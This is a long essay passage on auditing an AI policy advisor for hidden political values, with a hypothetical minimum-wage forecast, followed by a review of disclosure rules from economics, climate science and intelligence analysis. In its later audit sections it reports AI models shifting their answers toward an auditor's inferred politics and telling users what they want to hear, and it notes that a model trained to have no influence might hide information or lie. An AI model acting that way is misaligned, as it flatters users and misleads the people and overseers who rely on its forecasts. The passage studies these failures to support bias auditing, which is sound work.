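Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, looked for such a preference in everyday advice. They took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and advice from men and women, each with two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o identified the main value behind each option, and two of the researchers accepted 92% of a sample of 800 labels. The researchers then grouped 2,288 distinct values into four broad ones: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

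GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose one option in every dilemma. For each pair of broad values, Chen and colleagues calculated how often a model chose the option representing one value over the other. A value's score was the average of these rates against the other three values.

All three models favored growth over benevolence in every forum. About 92.5% of their choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

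The models had to choose without explaining themselves, so they couldn't ask what the person cared about or give conditional advice. Winsberg's point about beliefs and values also applies, because a model that recommends leaving a strained friendship might be putting growth first or predicting that the friendship will fail. GPT-4o both labeled the values and took the test, which could have affected the results. And a preference for growth in personal dilemmas doesn't show which side a model would take on minimum wages.

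Even so, the study gives a good reason not to let a model assume values that a user hasn't stated. If a council member asks, "Should I vote for the raise?" without saying how she ranks her aims, the advisor should ask what matters most to her, or give her the $115,000 threshold and let her decide which side of it she is on.

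## Testing an AI advisor for hidden values

Researchers found the preference for growth over benevolence in the Reddit dilemmas only by comparing thousands of recommendations, any one of which might have been sensible. To find out whether the council's advisor has a similar preference about wages, an auditor has to ask many questions, change one detail at a time, and check whether the answers differ in ways the change doesn't justify.

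### Five tests for the council's advisor

The easiest test is to ask for the best case for raising the minimum wage to 20 dollars, then start a new conversation and ask for the best case for keeping it at 15. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a failing model as one that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other. Unequal answers are not always a fault, because one side may have better evidence. The test can also miss a slant that both answers share, such as discussing jobs but not hours or prices.

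Next, the auditor can write two versions of a made-up study of an unfamiliar policy, keeping the sample, method and effect size the same but reversing who benefits. In one version, the policy raises hourly workers' incomes by 4% at shop owners' expense, and in the other it raises shop owners' incomes by 4% at the workers' expense. If the advisor calls the sample too small only when shop owners gain, it is requiring stronger evidence for results that favor owners. The policy has to be unfamiliar because earlier research on a real policy could justify doubting a surprising result. This test can't show which real studies the advisor would find or leave out. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, describe a similar method in which only the name in a text changes. They report that language models were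 biased against right-wing conservative parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain.

The auditor should then vary the user's stated politics, asking the same question as a union organizer and as a restaurant owner. The explanation might reasonably differ, but the 34% chance of losing more than 3,000 jobs should stay the same. Information stored in a user's account can also affect the answers. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT accounts views on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, then asked about other subjects in new conversations. Republican-leaning accounts got more answers about the economy and local matters, and Democratic-leaning accounts got more about democracy and global matters. The study was small and used GPT-4o, but it gives auditors a reason to test accounts with a history as well as new ones. If the answers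 differ, the auditor still won't know which, if any, is free of slant.

Checking that complementary probabilities sum to one needs only arithmetic. The auditor asks for the chance that the city will lose more than 3,000 jobs and, separately, for the chance that it won't. Suppose the evidence supports a probability p of the loss, but the advisor adds t to whichever outcome the question names and also shifts its estimate of the loss by b for political reasons. Its two answers are

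p + t + b and (1 − p) + t − b

The two answers add up to 1 + 2t, so the check detects t, the effect of the question's wording, but not b, the political lean. If p is 34%, t is 4 points and b is −5 points, the advisor answers 33% and 75%, which add up to 108%. The auditor can remove the wording effect by averaging 33% with 25% (100 minus 75), but the result, 29%, still includes the lean.

Having raters from each side judge the answers is the slowest and most expensive test, so it makes sense to do it last. In the largest example, Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans gave 180,126 ratings to answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business adds that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of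 the 30 questions. Raters can detect loaded wording that an auditor has stopped noticing. But their ratings measure perceived slant, and an accurate statement can look slanted to someone if it reflects badly on their party.

### Maximum equal approval

An auditor needs a rule for combining the raters' judgments. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval". Under this rule, the best answer to a controversial question is the one with the highest approval possible while the same percentage of people on each side approve. People approve of an answer if they think it fairly includes their perspective, even if they disagree with it or it also includes other views. Stray compares the rule to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

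Suppose 400 supporters and 400 opponents of the raise rate two answers to the question "What would the raise do?"

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 41% | 51.5% | 41% |
| B | 52% | 51% | 51.5% | 51% |

A and B have the same average approval across the two sides, but B wins because at least 51% of each side approves of it, while only 41% of opponents approve of A. The one-point gap between the two sides' approval of B is well within sampling error. Equal approval isn't enough by itself, since an answer that 30% of each side approved of would be less popular than B with both. The rule also protects the smaller side. If supporters made up 60% of residents, A would have more approval overall (53.6% to 51.6%), and a simple count of approvals would choose it.

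The rule can go wrong when one side is mistaken about the facts. Suppose many opponents believe that the raise will eliminate 20,000 jobs, which is more than seven standard deviations from the mean of the council's forecast. They might reject an answer that corrects them, so an answer that calls 20,000 "one of several estimates" could win. Stray acknowledges that the rule won't always give an ideal result, and he thinks better facts and arguments should change people's minds. The simplest fix is to check answers for accuracy first and let raters choose only among those that pass. Opponents would then have a say in how the advisor describes their concern about jobs, but not in whether the chance of a net loss is 79%. On some questions, though, the two sides won't trust the same fact-checker.

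### Neutrality by degrees

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no system could pass every test of this kind. Like Weber, Fisher and colleagues hold that neither a middle position nor inaction is neutral, and they add that inaction favors the stronger side. Nobody can be sure of an answer's consequences or the intent behind it, and models learn from text and feedback that contain people's biases. Fisher and colleagues still adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it.

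Four of the eight approaches apply to single answers. A model can refuse to answer, avoid the direct question, present every reasonable view, or label its answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system, which can give everyone the same answer, give each user a model that matches their politics, or publish a description of its biases. The last is to make available many models with different leanings.

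Refusing to answer, presenting every reasonable view, and avoiding the question all have drawbacks. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarizes a test of nine models on 7,314 political queries, in which refusals scored 100% on safety but poorly on usefulness. Presenting every reasonable view requires deciding which views are reasonable. Avoiding the question can also imply a position. If someone asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, it may seem to endorse that share.

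Some of these approximations also conflict. An advisor that adapts to each user's politics can't give everyone the same answer. The council has to decide which it wants before an auditor can report whether the advisor passed.

### What recent tests found

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* tested six chatbots on political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave exclusively left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, did so in 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. Giving both sides isn't always better, because some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, as The Decoder points out. Gemini was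 the only model to offer an argument for conquering new territory.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) found milder bias when it tested six models on writing tasks before Sweden's September 2026 election. It combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative), giving 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 texts in all. ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often than the others, and Grok differed most on topics such as migration, crime and gender. All six models were closest to the center-left Social Democrats, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) adds that the models largely complied when told to argue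 for or against a proposal.

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested AI models on Swiss politics in two ways. The models answered Smartvote, a voter questionnaire with questions such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. They also read the official summaries of 48 federal referenda from 2021 to 2026 and voted yes or no on each. On the questionnaire, eight leading models agreed 4 percentage points more with the left-wing Social Democrats than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referenda they agreed 22 points more with Die Mitte.

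Two of the eight models mostly voted no. Grok rejected 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral rejected 40, with no significant difference between progressive and conservative ones. A left-right score would miss this preference for the status quo. An advisor with this preference would oppose both the council's raise and a cut. The auditor should therefore add a paired question about a city that already has a 20-dollar minimum and is considering lowering it to 15.

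Barmettler's comparison has two limitations. The questionnaire had four possible answers, while the referenda had only two. The referenda were also over by the time the models voted, so some models may have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of the 48 referenda.

Models don't always look centrist when they vote on real motions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues had models vote on 15,765 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. They kept only the part of each motion that called for action, because the rest often contains persuasive language. The models came out left-leaning or centrist in all three countries. Most were small, and all, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, are now old, so current advisors may behave differently.

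### The companies' own measures

OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed measures of political bias in late 2025, and both have released newer models since. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checks answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's rhetoric, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models, which scored up to 0.138. Charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of answers more than charged conservative questions did.

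OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including those about recipes and homework, show any sign of political bias. If only one response in a hundred were political, the rate among political responses could be close to 1%.

Anthropic tested AI models for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of the pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic notes that it tested mostly US politics, used a single reply to each prompt, and couldn't set up every company's model the same way.

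In both tests, one model grades another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among people in a similar exercise, but two models can agree because they make the same mistake. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one of the responses had not engaged with the request. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A council that relies on a grading model should compare a sample of its grades with grades from raters on both sides.

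### Why the results conflict

OpenAI's models did worst in some of these tests and best in another.

| Test | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by Americans | Most slanted | Most neutral |
| Anthropic's paired requests | 89% even-handed | 97% even-handed |
| *Washington Post* questions | 80% left-leaning arguments only | 7% left-leaning arguments only |
| Swedish writing tasks | More neutral text than the other models | Similar to Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral |

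The tests used different versions of the models and set different tasks, which could explain some of this. A model that has to choose "agree" or "disagree" can't express doubt, but in an essay it can give both sides. A questionnaire about principles is therefore a poor guide to how an advisor will write a briefing. For the council, the auditor should use the kinds of requests that members make.

A model's answers can also change with the language of the question. When Barmettler put the referenda to models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, consistency across the four languages ranged from 50% for Mistral to 98% for GPT-5.4. An English-only audit isn't enough if some residents will question the council's advisor in Spanish.

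A model's answers may also shift toward the auditor's apparent politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models three standard political questionnaires and changed only what the asker said about themselves. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans 70% to 77% of the time when the asker gave no identity. This fell to 14% to 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85% to 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by the distance between the models' answers and the public's.

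The researchers then asked the models what answer the person wanted to hear. When the person stated no identity, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a self-described progressive. When asked to describe the person, they usually guessed a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual audit measures partly the model and partly its guess about who is asking. They still regard the left lean under default prompts as real.

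Their explanation fits the data, but others are possible. A model's report of what someone wants to hear may not reflect what produced its answer. The prompt was also slightly ambiguous, because a model could take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer in that role, which would be obedience rather than flattery. Either way, a single score from one prompt poorly predicts what a particular council member will see, so the auditor should report the range of answers across realistic users.

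### Judging an advisor by its influence

An advisor could pass all of these tests and still change people's minds in ways they would object to. Training it to have no influence would not solve this because, as Stray points out, such a model would act to keep people from changing their minds, perhaps by hiding information or lying. An auditor who wants to measure influence therefore needs some standard for which changes are acceptable.

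*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives its opinions, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups, questions competing experts and then gives its opinions again. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned most of them to discuss policy proposals with one of six models, while a control group talked to a model about travel. They then compared the changes in opinion on 65 proposals with the changes in four earlier deliberative polls. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it after the AI conversations too, but the control group showed no such pattern.

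One difference was that the deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models, unlike human opponents, may give people the answers they want to hear, but didn't test this explanation.

The benchmark assumes that the changes in a deliberative poll are good ones. Hewitt and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that the process exposes people to balanced information and opposing views. People who disagree about the raise could still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind. But experts choose the briefing materials, and the researchers concede that no such choice is free of bias. If those experts and a model's training text shared a slant, the model would match the poll for that reason. For example,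 if the briefing and the training text both left out the effect of the raise on hours, residents and AI users might move toward the same poorly informed opinion. A model might also depart from the poll because it mentioned something important that the briefing had missed.

A mismatch with the polls is therefore a good reason to examine the conversations, but a match is only weak evidence that the influence was legitimate. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the benchmark. The benchmark would also be hard to apply to the council's advisor unless somebody first held a deliberative poll on the wage.

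### Auditing a forecast

Nearly all of this work tests opinions, votes or essays rather than probabilities. The study of language models' economic causal reasoning comes closer because it scored predictions against published findings. A forecast audit would have two advantages over an opinion audit.

The probability an advisor gives should not depend on who asks. If an advisor recommends different policies to a union organizer and a restaurant owner, it may be responding to their different aims. If it gives them different chances of losing more than 3,000 jobs, at least one of them is getting a worse forecast. The council can test for this before anyone knows what happens to jobs. Suppose the advisor's answers vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 30 runs for each user, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1 point, so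 a five-point shift would be easy to detect. Detecting a constant five-point bias by comparing forecasts with outcomes takes hundreds of resolved questions.

Outcomes can also expose a lean that is the same for every user. Suppose an auditor collects 400 resolved policy questions. Before anyone sees the forecasts, raters from both sides mark which side a "yes" to each question would embarrass.

| A "yes" would embarrass | Questions | Average forecast | How often "yes" happened |
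|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of government intervention | 200 | 40% | 34% |
| Opponents of government intervention | 200 | 40% | 46% |

In these forecasts, the advisor overestimated the probability of bad news for one camp by an average of 6 percentage points and underestimated it for the other by 6. The errors cancel out overall, so its average prediction of 40% matched the 40% of events that happened. If the questions are independent, the 12-point difference between the camps is about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The auditor would have to repeat the test with different sources and a new set of questions to find the cause.

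## Disclosure rules the social sciences developed

An audit can show that an advisor's forecasts lean to one side, and retraining might reduce the lean. But any analysis still requires choices, such as which studies to exclude. Since the 1940s, social scientists and official advisors have written rules for disclosing these choices or the interests of the people who make them.

Some of these rules only warn readers that a value may have affected a result, while others let readers correct for it. Suppose the council learns that a restaurant chain paid for one of the studies behind its forecast. Members then know that the forecast may overstate job losses, but not by how much. If the advisor adds that dropping the study would lower the expected loss from 2,000 jobs to 1,700, and the chance of losing more than 3,000 from 34% to 30%, a member who distrusts the study can use the lower figures.

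### Myrdal's value premises

In 1938 the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal came to the United States to lead a study of Black Americans for the Carnegie Corporation, a philanthropic foundation. According to *Gunnar Myrdal's An American Dilemma (1944) as a Swedish Text*, the foundation never considered an American for the job. In *An American Dilemma*, Myrdal (1944) argued that bias enters social science through values that researchers hide, often from themselves, and he did not claim that an outsider would be free of it. Even to measure real wages, he pointed out, a researcher has to decide whether to count hourly or yearly pay and which goods people need.

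Myrdal's remedy was the value premise, a value stated at the start as the standard for the rest of the study. He wanted premises to be explicit, specific, consistent with one another and achievable. They also had to be relevant, meaning held by real people, and he gave priority to the values of large or powerful groups. Because groups disagree, he thought a study should ideally use several sets of premises and draw up a policy plan for each, much like the conditional advice the council could ask for.

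Myrdal's own premise was the American Creed, the ideals of liberty, equality and fair opportunity that he believed most Americans professed. He printed his value premises in italics to warn the reader and himself. Because of the Creed, Myrdal's study focused on discrimination in voting, courts, schools and jobs, which broke its promises. The Creed also narrowed the economic chapters. Myrdal assumed that there was nothing wrong with economic inequality in itself, so Black Americans' greater poverty did not by itself count as a social problem. A reader who thinks great inequality is unjust whatever its cause can see this premise, reject it and judge the same facts differently.

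However, that reader can't recover research that nobody did. Myrdal conceded that his premise had determined the whole direction of the research, and that he had applied other premises at only a few points, for lack of time and space. He also admitted that he knew the values of different groups mostly from impressions. His critics were the only people who enforced his rules.

The main objection is that a stated premise doesn't reveal the unstated ones. Myrdal and his wife Alva had studied "population quality" in Sweden in the 1930s, and they had made the American Creed the centerpiece of a propagandistic book they wrote there in the early 1940s. Readers could not have learned either fact from an italicized sentence about equality. Ralph Ellison's review, now online as Teaching American History's *An American Dilemma A Review*, praises the study but objects that Myrdal treated Black life as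 little more than a reaction to white pressure. Myrdal did state one relevant premise, that Black Americans would benefit from assimilating. But he also called their culture a "pathological" form of general American culture, as though that were a description. Authors can disclose only the values they notice, and Myrdal apparently didn't see this as a value judgment.

### Conflicts of interest in economics

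Financial ties are easier to disclose than a person's outlook because payments leave records. But before the 2008 financial crisis, many economists had no duty to disclose payments. In *Dangerous interconnectedness*, Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein (2012) examined 19 prominent academic economists who belonged to groups proposing financial reforms. Fifteen had ties to private financial firms, for example as founders, directors or consultants. Thirteen of those 15 disclosed no ties in any of the reviewed academic publications from 2005 to 2009. Eleven of the 15 had also testified, written for the media or spoken to the media, and eight of those 11 disclosed no ties when they did so.

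The sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it can't show how common the practice was among economists in general. The search probably missed some ties because it relied on résumés and other public sources. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein also cite a Reuters review of 96 testimonies to Congress by 82 academics, who left out their private financial ties almost a third of the time.

The American Economic Association (AEA), the main society for economists in the United States, announced stricter rules in *American Economic Association Adopts Extensions to Principles for Author Disclosure* (2012). Under the AEA's *Disclosure Policy*, authors who submit to its journals must say who funded the research. They must also name every interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in the past three years, including in-kind support such as data access. An interested party is anyone with a financial,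 ideological or political stake in the article. Authors must also report relevant board positions, the ties of close relatives, and whether anyone had the right to review the paper before it circulated. If an author breaks the rules, the AEA can reverse the paper's acceptance or attach a public notice to it.

These rules cover material interests but not convictions. In the AEA's *Disclosure Examples*, an author writing about family planning need not disclose religious beliefs, but an author writing about tax rates must disclose money from a pro-market foundation, even if the money paid for something else. An economist who opposes minimum wages but isn't paid to do so would have nothing to disclose.

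The policy has also worked poorly where it applies. Kate Conlow, writing for ProMarket, complains that readers have to download disclosures separately in a zipped file, and that authors need not disclose smaller payments. Outside its journals, the AEA only urges economists to follow its principles. Conlow's main example is a report on the beef industry that the US Department of Agriculture commissioned in 2021. The report played down the market power of the four largest meatpackers, and several contributors had ties to the industry. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, classed 39% of 2019–2023 papers in the *American Economic Review*, the AEA's best-known journal, as potentially conflicted. Only 2% of the economists they surveyed thought academic economists disclose their conflicts appropriately.

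Even a full disclosure rarely shows how far to adjust a result. Barrios and colleagues combined reviews of medical research and found that industry-sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant findings in the sponsor's favor. The difference was small in randomized trials, but in observational studies the odds were 22.4 times as high. A reader can therefore be more suspicious of a sponsored study if the researchers had more freedom in designing it. But the council can't use an average across medicine to work out how much to add to or subtract from a particular estimate of job losses.

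### Positionality statements

A positionality statement briefly describes a researcher's background and outlook, and how these might have affected the work. These statements are most common in research based on interviews and fieldwork, where the case for them is strongest. Low-paid workers might speak more freely about a raise to a former cook than to a restaurant owner's daughter, so readers have reason to want to know who asked the questions.

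*Positionality statements in science* (2024) extends this case to quantitative work. It argues that a researcher's position is more likely to matter when a study depends more on her implicit decisions, and that even statistical choices can depend on it. The paper distinguishes position from bias, but says a position can become a bias if the researcher doesn't acknowledge its effects. Journals can ask for a statement, but an editor can't verify a researcher's account of her own motives the way the AEA could verify a consulting fee.

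The sociologist Jukka Savolainen and three co-authors criticized positionality statements in *Positionality and Its Problems* (2023). They argued that nobody can write a credible one, because the position that might bias the research will also bias the author's account of that position. They also thought the statements were unnecessary, since science reduces bias by having other people check the work, and those people don't need to know the author's biography. Finally, they worried that the statements would weaken the norm of judging research on its merits.

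Recent experiments give some support to the last worry. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (2026) found that a researcher's view on abortion affected readers' trust more than twice as much as the researcher's expertise did. Barrios and colleagues found that trust in an author with known politics depended on the reader's own party. But both studies gave readers only bare facts about an author's politics, and a thoughtful statement might have a different effect.

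A positionality statement could help a reader correct a result only if researchers' outlooks predict what they find. Several studies have tested for this connection by giving many research teams the same data.

### Do researchers' views predict their results?

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. The teams first reproduced a published study, then designed their own analyses and submitted their plans before running them. Every researcher who finished became a co-author regardless of the result, so nobody needed a striking finding to be published.

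Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from 1,253 statistical models, no two of which were identical. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive and the rest were not significantly different from zero. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, found support for it in 23 and judged it untestable with these data in 12.

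Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the differences using 107 recorded features of the teams and their models, but 95.2% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. The teams' expertise and their views on immigration were not significantly related to their results.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thinks this makes social science look less reliable than it is. The teams could use six measures of policy support and at least two of immigration, so they were testing several hypotheses, and different answers were to be expected. Most estimates were also close to zero, in line with the published study that the teams had reproduced, and much of the variation was between models from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers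 receive a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. The two points are compatible, since a loosely worded question leaves more room for choice and social scientists often work on such questions.

Four years later, one of the original organizers helped reverse the finding about researchers' views. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, grouped teams by whether their members had said, before the analysis, that immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In the raw data, the average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, where a positive number means immigration increased support for social programs. After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, experience, skills and size, the gap grew from 0.033 to 0.085 (p = 0.008).

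Borjas and Breznau attribute about two-thirds of the adjusted gap to combinations of five choices, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants or by new arrivals. They think the 2022 analysis missed the effect because it compared teams while holding such choices constant. If politics affects results through a team's choice of model, comparing only teams that chose similar models will hide that effect.

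Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, dispute the new result. The adjustment for discipline compares teams within the same category, but the coding put some teams in categories of their own, with nothing to compare them with. This effectively removed 80 estimates by four teams, all of which went against the claimed pattern. When Auspurg and Brüderl restored them, the effect was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

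Whoever is right about the coding, the evidence is thin. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, the raw gap was small, and the result depends on how one classifies four teams, which makes it a poor basis for a general claim. With so few teams, the data also can't rule out a moderate bias.

Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, knowing a team's politics would have helped readers little, because politics and all the other team characteristics together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in estimates in their main model. The direction of a bias may also be unclear. A commenter on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, says that some libertarians favor immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for social programs, so a statement that an author is "pro-immigration" wouldn't show which result the author would welcome.

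### Disclosing choices instead of people

Auspurg and Brüderl could challenge the result without knowing Borjas's political views because the data and analytical choices were open to inspection. Several rules are meant to make such checks routine.

Preregistration is meant to keep researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only the most striking. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* calls such selective reporting a highly profitable strategy, since surprising results are easier to publish. If a policy has no effect and a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A researcher who preregisters puts the hypotheses, and often a full analysis plan, on a dated public record before seeing the results. The AEA's journals have a registration policy for randomized trials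 and require data and code for empirical papers, so that others can rerun the analysis.

Registration often leaves gaps in what gets reported. *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines and Publication Patterns in Economics* (2025) reports that many hypotheses registered with the AEA could not be found in published work up to nine years later. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) studied 15,992 test results and found no sign that registration alone reduced selective reporting, although registration with a detailed analysis plan seemed to.

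A plan can also be slanted from the start. An economist who expects the worst job losses in restaurants could register a study of restaurants only, follow her plan exactly and give the council an alarming figure. Preregistration would show that she hadn't changed her plan to get that figure, but not what she would have found in hospitals or warehouses. All of Breznau's teams also committed to plans, yet their results ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive.

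A multiverse analysis reports the result under many reasonable combinations of choices, as an advisor does when it runs 1,024 versions of the wage forecast. Readers who would have chosen differently can find the version they prefer. A many-analyst study is a slower way to get a similar spread of results, but it includes choices that no single team would have thought of. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes one in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same brain scans, and no two teams prepared the data in the same way.

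The weakness of a multiverse is that someone has to decide which versions are reasonable. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect of politics in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold for significance (p < 0.10). Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found no significant effect in 81. Both pairs used the same underlying data and could truthfully say that their result held up in most versions. The percentage of versions that support a conclusion is therefore not the probability that it is true. Readers have to see which choices change the answer, such as the coding of those four teams, and judge those choices for themselves.

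### Two rules from official advice

Official advisors often can't rerun their analysis 1,000 times, because they use judgment to combine many kinds of evidence. The IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, therefore asks its authors to write a traceable account of each key finding. Under its 2010 guidance, they describe the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree. They may also explain which standards of evidence they applied, what they assumed and how they reconciled conflicting studies. The account supplements the IPCC's likelihood scale, which uses terms like "likely" to express a finding's probability but doesn't include the reasoning behind it.

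The climate scientists Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider proposed traceable accounts to IPCC authors in 2000, but ten years later the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, still had to recommend them. The council criticized IPCC authors for expressing high confidence in statements supported by little evidence, including the widely quoted claim that crop yields in some African countries might fall by up to 50% by 2020. Reviewers can demand a better account of a finding, but the IPCC has no penalty comparable to withdrawing an acceptance. Because a traceable account reconstructs a group's reasoning afterward, it may also omit an argument that influenced the authors but that nobody wrote down.

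Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for US intelligence analysts. The government issued it in 2007, after analysts had wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They made this mistake partly because they treated their assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons almost as evidence. The directive requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. They must also state any assumption crucial to their argument and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

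A wage briefing in this style might report the job changes after raises in twelve other cities as evidence. It would then state the assumption that local employers will react the same way, and the judgment that the expected loss is 2,000 jobs. It would add that if local employers cut only half as many jobs, with the same spread of uncertainty, the chance of losing more than 3,000 would be 21% instead of 34%.

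Agencies review their own reports against the standards, and an ombudsman hears complaints. But when Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues (2019) had 15 people grade 64 practice reports using criteria based on the directive, individual raters' grades were unreliable. The researchers recommended using at least three raters for each report.

The standards also failed to keep politics out of analysis of the 2020 US election. The ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported in January 2021 that some analysts had seemed reluctant to describe China's actions as interference because they disagreed with the policies their work might support. Analysts who worked on Russia complained that managers had held back their findings because policymakers didn't like them. Russia and China analysts also used key terms differently, so similar actions could get different labels. Separating a report's evidence, assumptions and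 judgments doesn't reveal this kind of slant if each part looks reasonable within that report. A reader would have to compare the Russia reports with the China reports.

### Which rules let a reader correct a result

| Rule | What a reader can do |
|---|---|
| Value premises | Judge the same facts by a different value |
| Financial disclosure | Guess the direction of a bias, but rarely its size |
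| Positionality statement | Look for an influence, often without knowing its direction |
| Preregistration | Catch changes to the plan, but not a slant in it |
| Multiverse analysis | Use the version that fits their own assumptions |
| Traceable account | Dispute a particular step in the reasoning |
| Directive 203 | See what changes if a key assumption is wrong |

Readers can correct for a choice most precisely when a rule requires disclosing both the choice and the result under an alternative. If the advisor says only that it excluded unpublished studies, a council member who would have included them still can't tell how much that would change the result.

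Disclosures about people still help readers decide what to check. If a restaurant chain funded a study, readers have reason to rerun the forecast without it, and if an analyst says she opposes minimum wages, they have reason to examine how she measured job losses. These disclosures matter most when the analysis is secret or too complicated to rerun, because readers then have little else to judge it by.

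Elliott argues in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that disclosing a value-laden choice doesn't remove it. An economist can define gross domestic product carefully and report every result as conditional on that definition, but she has still chosen to measure a country's output instead of, say, its score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which also counts health and education. Similarly, an advisor could publish 1,024 versions of the job forecast, and a council member who cares most about whether parents have time for their children would find no errors in them, but none would address that concern.

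## Writing a disclosure for an AI advisor

A disclosure is useful only if readers respond to it sensibly, and experiments suggest that they often don't. Even if the council's advisor published its value premises, its funding and 1,024 versions of the forecast, members might be no better at judging the 34% figure.

### Admitting values and conflicts

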